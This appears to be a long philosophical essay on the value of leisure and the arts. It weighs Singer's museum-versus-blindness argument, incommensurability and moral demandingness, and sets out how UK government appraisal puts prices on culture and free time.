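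A performance of a requiem ends, and so do most leisure activities. People finish crosswords, knit jumpers and reach summits. Setiya advises reversing the usual order of reasons. Friends can build a matchstick model of a baseball stadium in order to spend time together, rather than the other way round. Nguyen's striving players do much the same.

The distinction between telic and atelic activities is different from the one between means and ends. Someone who goes for a stroll to regain her energy for work is doing something atelic purely as a means. Conversely, Setiya accepts that completing a project, such as proving a theorem, can be worthwhile for its own sake. So the residents can't show that singing has intrinsic value just by pointing out that it has no endpoint.

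Setiya still thinks projects have a drawback, because completing one removes it from your life, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". This seems too gloomy. A joiner who finishes a table can eat at it for thirty years. Setiya replies that enjoying what you have achieved is itself atelic. That is true, but she has this atelic enjoyment because she finished the table. He is also tempted, "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", by the idea that in an ideal life we could treat all our projects purely as means. But it is hard to imagine a good novelist treating finishing her novel that way.

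### If rest stopped making people productive

People who want shorter hours often argue that rest makes workers more productive, because employers will listen to that argument. Suppose a firm gives its staff Friday afternoons off and finds they get as much done as before. The firm has a good reason to continue, and a defender of leisure has no reason to object, since the staff keep their free time.

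Suppose a safe pill could leave people as fresh in ten minutes as a whole weekend would. They would have much less need to rest, but I suspect most would take the pill and still spend the weekend on something they enjoy, such as a trip to the seaside. If free time were only for recovery, it would make more sense to take the pill on Friday evening and go back to work.

By the productivity argument, they would lose only the output of a Saturday. If an employer asks what the extra output is for, the likely answer is that it lets people afford things they enjoy, such as weekends at the seaside. Someone who rests only to work, and works only to pay for rest, is like the man who eats in order to work and works in order to eat.

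The argument has odd implications even while the effect lasts. The right amount of free time would be whatever gets the most work out of people. If the staff got the most done with one Sunday off in three, that would be the ideal arrangement. Retired people, who make up a good part of many choirs, would have no reason for leisure at all, because they have no output to restore.

*Josef Pieper on the Spiritual Life* (Notre Dame Press) quotes Pieper's view that leisure is "plainly impossible to achieve" unless we think of it as meaningful in itself. This is too strong, since people take up walking on a doctor's orders and come to love it. But the walk becomes leisure only once they love it, because someone who keeps checking whether he feels restored yet is still, in a way, at work.

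### Leisure and slavery

The leisure that Aristotle admired depended on slaves, and he defended slavery. In *Politics*, he describes a slave as a living tool and remarks that masters who can afford a steward to manage their households spend their time on philosophy or politics. In his ideal city, the citizens would not farm or trade, because they need leisure for virtue and public life. One might suspect that the claim "work is for the sake of leisure" reflects the outlook of a slave-owner whose work is done by others.

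Russell, who called the morality of work "the morality of slaves", answered that the labour of the many was valuable "not because work is good, but because leisure is good". He thought modern machinery made it possible to share leisure fairly. The history of slavery also supports him, because part of what slave-owners took from slaves was their time, and this was a loss to the slaves only if free time is worth having.

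Aristotle wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves. Weavers have long had such machines. The lyre is different, because a lyre that played itself would free a slave who had to entertain guests but would be no use to someone who wanted to play.

The objection is stronger against Aristotle's contempt for work. He thought that all paid employment degrades the mind, and that even a liberal art does similar harm to a free man who pursues it too closely in order to perfect it. That would condemn every professional musician, including any conductor the choir might hire. We can drop this part of his view and keep the claim that work should leave people time for other things. A caretaker still has to unlock the music room on a Sunday, but can be paid for it and have another day off.

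### The goods of work

Work can be worth doing for its own sake too. Russell doubted this, at least for manual work, and said he had never heard a working man claim to be happiest when morning came and he could return to his toil. But Russell was thinking mainly of people who moved heavy things, and a joiner, a surgeon or a teacher might well say something similar. Hurka's account of achievement explains why, since their work is difficult and does some good.

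This undermines one of Aristotle's arguments, that a busy man has not yet reached his end and so must look for happiness in leisure. A joiner cutting a dovetail hasn't finished the chair, but she may already have what she wants from the afternoon. Setiya would encourage her to see it that way, since he advises the scientist to solve problems partly for the sake of working on them.

So leisure is not the only source of intrinsic value, and nobody needs to claim that it is. But unlike a job, it doesn't also have to satisfy an employer or a customer. If the joiner slows down at work because she is enjoying the dovetail, she may lose the order, whereas at home she can take a year over one chair. Many jobs also offer far fewer of these goods than joinery does, and a person who packs boxes all day may have to find most of them outside work.

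### Empty evenings

Much free time is dull. Keynes looked forward to the age of leisure with "dread", because people had been trained "too long to strive and not to enjoy". He thought most of the rich of his day, who already had all the free time they wanted, had failed disastrously at using it. Aristotle said much the same of the Spartans, whose laws prepared them only for war. He said such states lost their edge in peacetime, like unused iron, and he blamed the lawgiver for never teaching them to live at peace.

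Russell agreed that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly stops. He thought that people preferred passive pleasures, such as the cinema and the radio, because work had used up their energy, and that with more free time they would go back to active ones. Retired people are a partial test of this, and many of them watch a lot of television. Habit or poor health may explain some of that, but tiredness from work can't fully explain the preference for passive pleasures.

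An hour off work may be worth very little in itself, because its value depends on what people do with it. A defender could say that a dull evening isn't real leisure. That is true if leisure is defined as time spent on something worthwhile, but then no amount of boredom could count against leisure. Russell proposed a four-hour day, but his more important proposal was that education should give people tastes that would help them use their free time. He had in mind things like country dancing as much as anything highbrow.

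Keynes quotes the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever". In the epitaph, heaven rings with sweet music, but she will have nothing to do with the singing. Her wish was reasonable after a lifetime of scrubbing floors, and a defence of leisure should leave room for people who want to be idle. But Keynes thought life without work would be tolerable only for those who joined in the singing, "and how few of us can sing!" He was probably too pessimistic, since most people can learn to sing well enough to enjoy it if they have somewhere to practise.

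## Choosing between art and saving lives

Money spent on a choir's rehearsal space could instead prevent people from going blind. The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar comparison in "Good Charity, Bad Charity", a *New York Times* article published in August 2013. He had read on the website of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which advises wealthy donors, that there is obviously no objective answer to the question of which cause to support. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development* (2013), the transcript of a talk, he explains that he chose an easy case to show that there is sometimes an objective answer.

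### One gift and two uses for it

Imagine a donor with $100,000. She could give it to an art museum that is building a new wing, or to a charity that prevents trachoma, an infectious disease that slowly blinds people in poor countries. The arts journalist Judith Dobrzynski, in *Peter Singer Says*, quotes his figures:

- The wing costs $50 million, and a million people a year will enjoy it for fifty years, which makes 50 million better visits. The donor pays 1/500 of the cost, so she can take credit for 100,000 of them.
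- Preventing one case costs $100, so the same gift would spare 1,000 people fifteen years of poor sight followed by fifteen years of blindness.

For each person the charity spares from blindness, then, the museum could improve 100 visits. Singer imagines a demon who blinds one in every 100 people who see the new wing for fifteen years. He says you would have to be "nuts" to go in, and that the wing wouldn't be worth the risk even if the demon blinded only one visitor in 1,000. An angry blog post with the same title as his article, *Good Charity, Bad Charity* (2013), objects that there is no demon. That is true, but Singer uses the demon only to make one person face both outcomes.

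If you would not accept a one in 1,000 risk of blindness to visit the wing, you must value 1,000 visits less than preventing one case of blindness. The charity would prevent 1,000 cases, which would then be worth more than a million visits, while the museum offers only 100,000. Singer therefore concluded that the charity gives "at least 10 times the value". In his talk he said he would want odds in the millions before he seriously considered going in. At one in a million, the charity would be 10,000 times better.

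This assumes that people weigh risks in proportion to their size, which they often don't. Someone in the United States who drives fifty miles each way to an exhibition accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying on the road, usually without thinking about it. A demon is more frightening than driving, so the imaginary case may exaggerate how much people would give up to avoid the risk, though Singer's conclusion would hold even if the exaggeration were large.

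Singer's method of evaluating by efficiency is more ambitious than the council's. The officers counted only healthy years, whereas Singer wants to count every kind of good, including the good of looking at pictures. He is a leading advocate of *effective altruism*, which *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (Crary, 2021) describes as a programme for doing the "most good" for the money or time spent.

His argument needs these steps:

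1. People who give money away should give it where it will do the most good.
2. The good that a gift to the museum does is the sum of the visits it improves.
3. Museum visits and blindness belong on a single scale of better and worse.
4. The donor is free to give to either cause.
5. On that scale, the trachoma charity does at least ten times as much good.
6. So she should give to the trachoma charity.

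Saying that art is good for its own sake doesn't contradict any of the premises of Singer's argument. Singer can agree that an hour with a Vermeer has intrinsic value, because he is asking how much good each gift does, not what kind. If looking at paintings is worth doing for its own sake, so is looking at your children's faces, and a blind person can do neither. One thing with intrinsic value can also be much better than another, as a two-week holiday is better than an afternoon off. So anyone defending the gift to the museum has to reject one of the premises.

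### Whether the donor has to choose

Most replies from the arts world said Singer had set up a false choice. Americans for the Arts published one letter under the heading "Either-Or is Harmful to Charities and Society". The blog post argued that health care is a job for governments, and that if everyone who gives to the arts switched to health, museums, orchestras and dance companies would collapse.

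The donor can't make governments do more about trachoma, though they probably should, and people will go blind while she waits. She can split her gift, but each dollar can still go to only one cause. Createquity, an arts-policy blog that took Singer's challenge seriously, imagined an effective altruist comparing a future in which the museum gets its money and some people live with one in which the museum struggles and more people live.

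The more interesting worry, that every donor would switch from the arts to preventing blindness, doesn't apply to Singer's example, which was an extra wing for a museum that would exist anyway. If donors did abandon the arts, the few remaining museums would matter more to their visitors, and the charities would run out of cases of blindness that are cheap to prevent. At some point the next $100,000 might do more good at a museum, and by Singer's own argument, the donor should then give it there.

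Laura Zucker, who ran the Los Angeles County Arts Commission, asked what would happen if the charity failed to reach the people who needed it, while the museum hired local people who could then afford health insurance. The question is fair, but it accepts Singer's way of deciding. If the charity were expected to do ten times as much good as the museum, it could miss four out of five of the people it meant to reach and still do twice as much.

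Some money can't be redirected to other causes. Singer (2015), in *The logic of effective altruism*, wrote that the money the Metropolitan Museum and the Museum of Modern Art were spending on their buildings would have done more good restoring poor people's sight. But he didn't think the museums should have spent it that way, because that would presumably have breached their founding deeds. He wondered whether they could pay to restore the sight of people who would then come and look at the art. In an interview with Altmann he was stricter, and said no museum should buy a $100 million work when the money could restore sight to two million people.

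The council is in a similar position to the museums, since its residents pay it to provide local services. An officer who sets this aside and uses Singer's argument against the music room would have to use it against the clinic as well, because the same money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets. Charities that distribute nets are commonly estimated to save a child's life for about $5,000, so £200,000 would save around fifty children, whereas the clinic offers ten years of healthy life in total. GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, stopped looking at American ones because it didn't think any of them could compete with charities in poor countries.

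### Whether a museum is worth the sum of its visits

Dobrzynski replied that the benefits of museums are not entirely quantifiable. She had once covered environmental policy, where economists kept finding that regulations cost more than they were worth because they had no way to put a figure on clean air, though they have since developed some crude measures. Her comparison is a good warning against treating an unmeasured benefit as zero, but Singer didn't do that. He asked people what risk they would take for a museum visit, and they can consider anything about the visit when they answer.

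Visitors who judge what a visit is worth to them are unlikely to consider what the museum does for anyone else. The new wing might give local children somewhere to draw, or let curators save a collection that would otherwise rot in a basement. If Wolf is right that a painting can be good beyond the benefit it gives anyone, visitors will leave out that value too. So the total value they put on their visits is probably too low, though nobody has shown that it is ten times too low.

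How long the wing lasts makes more difference. If it stood for 500 years, as many cathedrals have, and drew the same crowds, the donor could take credit for a million visits. A risk of one in 1,000 would then no longer show that the charity was better. At a risk of one in a million, the charity would still be 1,000 times better.

ArtReview's *Why Effective Altruists Fear Art* takes a much longer view, suggesting that making art may do more for future people than trying to prevent catastrophes, because we can't predict what those people will need. For example, people left handprints in a cave in what is now Argentina thousands of years ago, and we can still be grateful for them. The article also holds that we can't really say what good comes from art. If so, it is hard to see how we could know that art does more good than preventing a catastrophe.

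The hand prints are beautiful and show that art can last. But the people who made them needed only pigment and a wall, while Singer was discussing a $50 million building. Even a donor who cared only about art might do more for it by buying violins for schools than by funding that building.

### Proust and mosquito nets

In 2025, David Edmonds published *Death in a Shallow Pond*, a history of Singer's best-known thought experiment. Singer asks whether you would ruin your shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, and compares this with giving money to save children abroad. Becca Rothfeld reviewed the book for *The Washington Post* and wrote that effective altruists seem oblivious to many goods. "No one is dying of not reading Proust", she wrote, but many people lead "hollower and shallower lives" because they have so little access to the arts. She asked whether we should merely save as many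 lives as possible, or also try to enrich them.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *When, exactly, should we prioritize the arts over saving lives?* He pointed out that "also" makes it sound as if the enrichment requires no sacrifice. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child for about $5,000, so anyone who wants to move its money to the arts should admit that more children will die. Chappell says he accepts trade-offs of this kind himself, since he now thinks reducing the risk of human extinction is even more important than saving individual lives. He complains that he has never seen a critic of effective altruism admit the trade-off and then explain why it is justified.

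He is right about "also", but he was unfair to suggest that Rothfeld thinks shallow lives aren't worth saving until people have read her favourite books. She wrote that such lives are missing something, and you can believe that about someone and still care whether they live.

Chappell notes that many of the charities effective altruists support also enrich lives, for example by giving poor people money to spend as they choose. One of them, GiveDirectly, gives families in rural Kenya $1,000 each. Singer said in his talk that the most common large purchase is a metal roof, because thatch leaks and costs about $40 a year to replace, out of an income of around $500. This suggests that many of the families want a dry home first, though it doesn't show that they care less about music than Rothfeld does. They are in a better position than a donor to judge what they need most.

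Rothfeld might answer that some things are worth a great risk to life, and people behave as though this were true. Climbers on Everest accept something like a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. By Singer's method, a hundred climbs are worth at least one life to the climbers, so his demon example doesn't always count against activities that people pursue for their own sake. But a hundred places on an expedition, at perhaps $50,000 each, cost $5 million, and the same money would save about 1,000 children. Singer's conclusion depends more on how cheaply a donor can save a stranger than on how little people value art and play.

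### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Critics of Singer often say that he is comparing apples with oranges. Philosophers discuss this complaint as a problem of *incommensurability*. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says they have applied the word to a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Sometimes it means only that two things share no unit of measurement. This is no problem for Singer, since you can prefer an orange to a rotten apple without a common unit. In a stronger sense, two goods are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

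The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. You might conclude that they are equally good. But suppose the law firm offers her an extra £500 a year. The legal career is now slightly better than it was, yet it still doesn't seem better than the musical one. If the two had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the better choice. So they weren't equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out this *small-improvement argument* in general form:

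1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better.

Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know enough to tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald". Learning more about the two careers may not settle which is better, just as counting a man's hairs won't always settle whether he is bald.

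Ruth Chang thinks such options can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, and their fields were so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the line, such a small improvement can't make him incomparable with the next. So he must be comparable with Michelangelo too, though neither is better and they aren't equal.

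What someone may choose depends on which of these views is right:

| How the two options compare | What the chooser may do |
|---|---|
| One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Try to find out more, since she may not know which choice is justified |
| It is vague which is better | Possibly either, since it may be just as vague which choice is justified |
| They are on a par | Take either |
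| They can't be compared at all | Take either, if a choice only has to be no worse than the alternatives; on Chang's view, neither choice is objectively rational |

Being free to choose either option can leave the town worse off. Suppose the council builds the music room, later swaps it for a clinic slightly worse than the one it turned down, and then swaps that for a music room slightly worse than its first. Each swap looked permissible, but the town ends up with a worse music room. Chang answers that when two options are on a par, you can commit to one and so give yourself a new reason to stay with it. The economist and philosopher John Broome says that you may change your mind, as long as you disown your earlier choice.

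Raz also has an argument about attitudes. If a stranger offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably be insulted, and part of being a good companion is refusing to treat companionship as something with a price. Some people feel the same about putting a price on art. But museums buy paintings, and a curator can bid for a Vermeer without loving it any less. Elizabeth Anderson has a milder objection to comparing: ranking all works of art by their value would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that we sometimes need to compare, and a donor deciding where to send $100,000 is a good example.

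None of this justifies funding the museum wing. Incommensurability is plausible when two options are fairly close in value, but one can still be clearly better when they are further apart, as with Mozart and the bad sculptor. A concert career may be neither better nor worse than a legal one, but it is better than a legal career that ends in prison for fraud. Sparing 1,000 people from blindness seems clearly better than improving 100,000 museum visits, and it would still seem better if the charity could spare only 900. If it could spare only one, I would find the choice hard, and a slightly better café in the new wing wouldn't make it easier. So a donor may reasonably choose either option in some cases, but Singer's isn't one of them. The council's choice between two extra years of healthy life, with music, and ten years without it is a much better candidate.

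### Whether we must always do the most good

The premise that people should do the most good they can is the easiest to doubt, but Singer doesn't need one that strong. In 1972 he argued that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, a weaker principle that Neri quotes in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*. People can accept this without being utilitarians, and a museum wing doesn't seem comparable in moral importance to 1,000 people's sight.

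Kagan (1982), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, describes how most people react to the stronger premise. If we must always do whatever has the best results, there is no limit to the sacrifices morality can require. A woman who spends $500 a year on her choir could instead use the money to save a child's life every ten years. Most people think it would be generous of her to give up singing for this, but not obligatory.

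The British philosopher Bernard Williams offered one explanation in *Against Utilitarianism*, using the example of George, a newly qualified chemist who can get a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do more harm. Williams thought that a theory that simply tells George to take the job ignores how closely people's actions are connected to the projects that make their lives their own. Rothfeld also appeals to Williams, quoting his remark that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves. Chappell replies that this turns ethics into a form of self-indulgence, but refusing to make weapons, as George does, is hardly self-indulgent.

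Singer (2015) gives a better reply in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, where he points out that doing the most good can itself be someone's project. Matt Wage, a philosophy student, turned down a graduate place at Oxford to work on Wall Street and give away a six-figure sum. Ian Ross earned $400,000 in 2014 and kept $20,000 of it. These examples show that people can live this way without losing themselves, but not that someone who would rather play the oboe has to. In the same lecture, Singer asks why anyone should choose a career in philosophy that makes no difference to how people live, but he says the corresponding question about the arts is too large to address there.

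Williams didn't think that personal projects always take priority, either. In another of his cases, a man called Pedro will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. As Venkatesh notes, Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" that Jim should shoot. So to defend giving to the museum, a donor has to say how much her projects may count, not just that art is one of them.

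Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed a *prerogative* that lets people give their own concerns extra weight. These concerns needn't be selfish, and Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, stresses that they can include the well-being of one particular person. In the simplest version, you multiply the importance of your own concerns by a fixed number and then do whatever comes out best.

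The multiplier is difficult to choose. Suppose that, counted impartially, a year of singing is worth a thousandth of a child's life. The choir member's $500 is a tenth of the cost of saving a child, so to justify singing she has to count her own concerns a hundred times over. But the same multiplier would let her leave a child to drown if the cold water would ruin her voice for more than ten years, and few people would accept that. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* argues for a prerogative in which the strength of the reasons doesn't rise in proportion to the losses involved. This may avoid such results, but it also makes the prerogative harder to apply.

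Kagan rejects Scheffler's defence of this freedom and two other defences, including the idea that our own projects are incommensurable with the general good. That idea seems to permit too much. If the choir were incommensurable with any amount of good to other people, its members could let a whole city go blind to rehearse. White (2017), in *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, considers whether personal autonomy could justify the freedom instead. This is more promising, since people don't have much say in their own lives if they are morally required to spend every evening in a particular way.

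### Not having to apply for permission

Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, thinks it is a mistake even to ask what morality permits. She imagines a moral saint, a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Nobody needs any particular one of these activities, but a life without anything like them seems to her "strangely barren". She is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints.

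A utilitarian can reply that he allows for hobbies, since they make people happy and may help them do more good. Wolf answers that he would value them in the wrong way. He would have to keep checking whether another hobby would produce a little more happiness, and switch if it did. Someone who loves roses for their beauty wouldn't give them up just for that. Wolf thinks roses make people happy because they are worth loving, and she later made a similar argument about *Middlemarch*.

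Chappell should find Wolf a satisfying opponent, because Wolf admits the drawbacks of her view. She says that no plausible argument could justify the effort of making a duck pâté in pastry against the good the same effort could do elsewhere, and that haute cuisine depends on a decision not to justify every activity this way. She calls the happiness that she and her neighbours would gain from a more rounded life "pathetically small" beside what a devoted altruist could achieve, and accepts that Mother Teresa is morally better than Katharine Hepburn. But she denies that it is always better to be morally better, or that our lives are so completely subject to morality that we must "apply for permission" to learn the oboe.

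Robert Adams, from whom Wolf later borrowed the phrase about enjoying the excellent, objected in *Saints* (Adams, 1984) that real saints are rarely dull. People found St Francis fascinating, and there are joys that only saints know. This is a good correction to Wolf's picture of a bland, humourless saint. But it doesn't answer her point about the roses, because an altruist can be wonderful company and still be ready to give them up as soon as the calculation changes.

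Wolf's argument defends playing the oboe better than it defends donating to museums. Practicing is part of the player's own life, whereas a donor who gives $100,000 to a museum's building fund is trying to do good for strangers, so it is reasonable to ask whether other strangers need the money more. Many gifts fall between these two cases. Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, for thirty years, spent little except on books and left her savings to the city's library and seven local schools. Rubenstein, in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, notes that effective altruists think she gave to the wrong cause. They may be right about where the money would have done the most good, but her gift continued a lifelong commitment, and it would be strange to call it a moral failing.

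Some people who accept Singer's argument compromise too. Rachel Maley, an artist who wrote for The Life You Can Save's *Give effectively to make your good deeds better*, reduced or stopped her gifts to museums and orchestras after she came across Singer's work, but she still gives to her local youth orchestra. She also writes that we must eliminate extreme poverty before we can have a world full of creative people, but poor people have always sung and danced.

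Council officers can't fund the music room just because they love choirs, since a council has no life of its own to lead. But its residents do, and they can reasonably want some of their taxes to support what they care about, just as members of a tennis club can spend their subscriptions on new nets. Wolf can't say how much of their taxes should go to this, because she doubts that any theory could determine, even for one person, when and how far to put morality first.

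## How governments put numbers on culture and free time

Governments have to decide how much tax money to spend on culture, even if no theory can determine the right amount. In the United Kingdom, officials proposing public spending follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), a guide to comparing costs and benefits. Many English councils also require it, so the officers choosing between the music room and the clinic may have to use it.

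The guide recommends *social cost-benefit analysis*. Officials list the good and bad effects each option would have on people in the UK, value as many as they can in pounds, and subtract the costs from the benefits. They start from market prices where these exist. But the Natural History Museum in London is free, and people who admire an old house on their way to work don't pay its owner, so economists need another way to price benefits like these.

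The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) has been collecting such prices since 2021 through its Culture and Heritage Capital programme. In *Embedding a Culture and Heritage Capital Approach*, Sagger and Bezzano (2024) treat a theatre or an art collection as capital that yields services over time, much as environmental economists treat a forest. The programme's research list, *Culture and Heritage Capital*, links to a database of ready-made values, so a council can look up a figure instead of paying for its own survey.

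### Asking people what they would pay

Most of these values come from *contingent valuation*, which means asking people what they would pay for something they can't buy. It usually works like this:

1. Researchers describe the thing and what will happen to it without more money.
2. They explain how people would pay, for example through a donation or a tax, and how often.
3. Each person chooses the most she would pay from a list of amounts, called a payment card.
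4. The researchers average the answers and multiply by the number of people the sample represents.

They can also ask people who don't visit. In an earlier study by the innovation charity Nesta, which covered four free museums, visitors would have paid an average entry fee of £6.42 to prevent closure, and non-visitors would have given £3.48 a year.

Economists call the amount non-visitors would pay *non-use value*. Nolan and West trace the idea to environmental economics and a 1967 paper by John Krutilla, who noted that some people are glad wilderness exists even though they would hate to be in it. Non-use value includes *existence value* (from knowing the thing exists), *bequest value* (from leaving it to future generations) and *altruistic value* (from other people's enjoyment of it now).

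The most recent official estimate is in DCMS's *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage report* (2026). The consultancy Alma Economics surveyed more than 13,000 UK adults in four experiments. In one of them, it asked people who hadn't visited the Natural History Museum for three years what they would give to preserve it. Those who considered a yearly donation with no end date offered £11.95 a year on average. Other groups answered the same question with different payment terms:

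| Payment | Average answer | Total value per person |
|---|---|---|
| One-off donation | £13.39 | £13.39 |
| Yearly donation for three years | £12.45 | £36.09 |
| Yearly tax for three years | £14.02 | £40.64 |
| Yearly donation, no end date | £11.95 | £112.59 |
| Monthly donation, no end date | £1.89 | £144.09 |

Later payments count for less in the totals. Where payments had no end date, the totals also depend on how long people expected to keep paying.

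People seem to have had about £12 in mind, whether they were asked about paying once or every year. If the sample represented 50 million non-visitors, the museum's value would be about £670 million based on the one-off question and about £5.6 billion based on the open-ended yearly question.

Smaller changes to the surveys also affected the results. The surveys normally warned people not to overstate what they would pay. Leaving out this warning raised the average stated amount by 30 per cent, and putting the highest amounts first on the payment card raised it by 36 per cent.

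The most damaging result is that people would give little more to prevent a larger loss. Non-visitors would give £5.55 to stop the museum closing three galleries and £6.18 to stop it closing six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doubling the number of schoolchildren who would lose the museum's outreach sessions made no clear difference either. In another of the experiments, the average gift to preserve the whole museum was only £8.43. DCMS suggests that people may struggle to imagine how much is at stake, or may be paying for a *warm glow*, the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause.

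People can reasonably offer money to a museum in a survey without considering how much it would achieve, just as someone can put £10 in a lifeboat collection without asking how many sailors it will save. But such an amount is a gift, not a price. The surveys are good evidence that many people care about a museum they don't visit, but they don't reliably show how much it is worth spending to keep three more galleries open, which is the kind of decision officials usually face. HM Treasury warns that answers to such surveys are often biased or inconsistent, and prefers evidence from what people do, such as how far they travel to a free site.

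How much people would pay also depends on what they can afford, and in several of the experiments the most common reason for offering nothing was being unable to afford it. To correct for this, the Green Book lets analysts give more weight to benefits that go to poorer people. The weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. A £1 benefit to people on half the national median income therefore counts as about £2.46 (2^1.3).

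### Turning life satisfaction into money

Another method uses people's satisfaction with their lives instead of asking them to put a price on anything. The Office for National Statistics asks people to rate how satisfied they are, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Analysts then estimate how much a project changes these ratings. A one-point change for one person for one year is a *WELLBY*, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year.

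HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Adjusting for inflation, DCMS puts the 2025 value at £15,900. The guidance was still current in June 2026, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to it in the House of Commons (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

Suppose an arts project costs £1.3 million in 2019 prices. To find out whether it breaks even, an analyst would:

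1. Divide the cost by the value of a WELLBY: £1,300,000 ÷ £13,000 = 100 WELLBYs.
2. Estimate how much the project raises life satisfaction, ideally by comparing people who took part with similar people who didn't. Say it is a quarter of a point.
3. Multiply by the number of people and the number of years: 400 people × 0.25 points × 1 year = 100 WELLBYs.

So the project breaks even if 400 people gain a quarter of a point for a year, or if 800 people gain it for six months. It would need 130 WELLBYs at the low end of the Treasury's range and about 81 at the high end.

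A quarter of a point is a large gain to expect from an arts project. In the DCMS surveys, people with jobs were only 0.14 of a point more satisfied than otherwise similar people who were neither working nor retired. A weekly choir might raise a lonely person's satisfaction by more than that, but an evening at the opera almost certainly won't. HM Treasury says that one-off events will probably affect the answers only if the survey comes very soon afterwards. If the average gain were a twentieth of a point, the project would need 2,000 people.

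The sum also treats 400 people gaining a quarter of a point as equal to 100 people gaining a whole point, and a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 7 to 8. It doesn't show whether another project could produce 200 WELLBYs for the same money. It counts only changes in people's satisfaction with their lives. Someone who comes away from *Guernica* understanding more about war may be no more satisfied, and if she is less satisfied, the sum counts her visit as a harm. It would also give a great opera and a mediocre one the same value if they raised their audiences' scores equally.

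The officers can't fill these gaps just by adding other figures. The healthy years they expect from the music room probably make people more satisfied, so adding those years to the WELLBYs would count some benefits twice. Sagger and Bezzano warn of this overlap, and of a similar one between life satisfaction and what people say they would pay.

Even the price of a WELLBY is based on what people would pay. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end of the price range is meant to fit the government's existing value for a year of good health, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The Green Book cites the value of a healthy year as an example of a price found by asking people.

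The two methods can also disagree about the same event. When Anglian Water studied sewage flooding inside customers' homes, it valued the damage at £145,220 per property using the life-satisfaction method and £101,500 by asking customers what they would pay. For flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. HM Treasury points out that the higher figures came from people whose homes had flooded and the lower ones from people imagining a lower risk of it. Methods that differ this much on flooding would probably also disagree on the value of music.

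### Pricing an hour at the wage

Free time has no market price, but people often give up pay to have it. The American economist Gary Becker built a theory on this in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965). Suppose a decorator takes home £15 an hour and can work as much as she likes. If another free hour were worth more than £15 to her, she would work less, and if it were worth less, she would work more. So she stops working when another free hour is worth about £15 to her.

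In Becker's theory, the full cost of an activity includes the value of the time it takes. A three-hour concert with a £20 ticket costs £65 for a decorator who takes home £15 an hour and £170 for a solicitor who takes home £50 an hour. This explains why a busy person may turn down a free concert.

Using the wage to value leisure is much less successful. Many people can't choose their hours, and Becker recognised that time may cost less in the evenings and at weekends, when many firms are closed. Retired singers have no wage to give up, but that doesn't make their rehearsals worthless. The wage also measures only the value of the last free hour. Someone who has one free hour a week would probably want much more than £15 to give it up.

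It would be a mistake for the council's officers to value the room's 8,000 hours of music-making at £15 an hour, or £120,000 in total. Even if every singer earned that wage, most of them would have had those evenings free anyway, so the room adds the difference between singing and whatever they would have done instead. The wage doesn't measure that difference, or how good an hour is for the person who has it. If wages did measure how good an hour is, the solicitor's evening in the choir would be worth more than three times the decorator's, though they are singing the same piece.

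The Green Book's value of travel time reflects what people would pay to arrive sooner. That is reasonable for a commuter who wants to be home, but a council can't use it to work out what an hour is worth to people who would like it to last longer.

### What existence value measures

Existence value is what people would pay to keep something, such as a museum, even if they will never visit it. It resembles intrinsic value because these people can't be valuing the museum as a means to their own visits, but it depends on what they can afford and what they have heard of. If a recession makes people poorer, they will offer less, and the museum's existence value will fall even though the museum hasn't changed. A masterpiece that nobody has heard of has no existence value, because nobody would offer to pay for it.

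Existence value can also depend on a mistake. Art lovers would presumably have paid a lot to save van Meegeren's fake Vermeers before the forgery was discovered. A survey would have measured their attachment accurately, but that attachment depended on the false belief that Vermeer had painted the pictures.

In the DCMS surveys, the most common reason people gave for being willing to pay for the museum was its importance for future generations. Many of these people aren't claiming that the museum is good for its own sake, and may value it as a means to other people's learning and enjoyment. Someone who thinks a fossil collection is worth keeping even if nobody benefits from it can also name a sum, but the sum won't show which view she holds.

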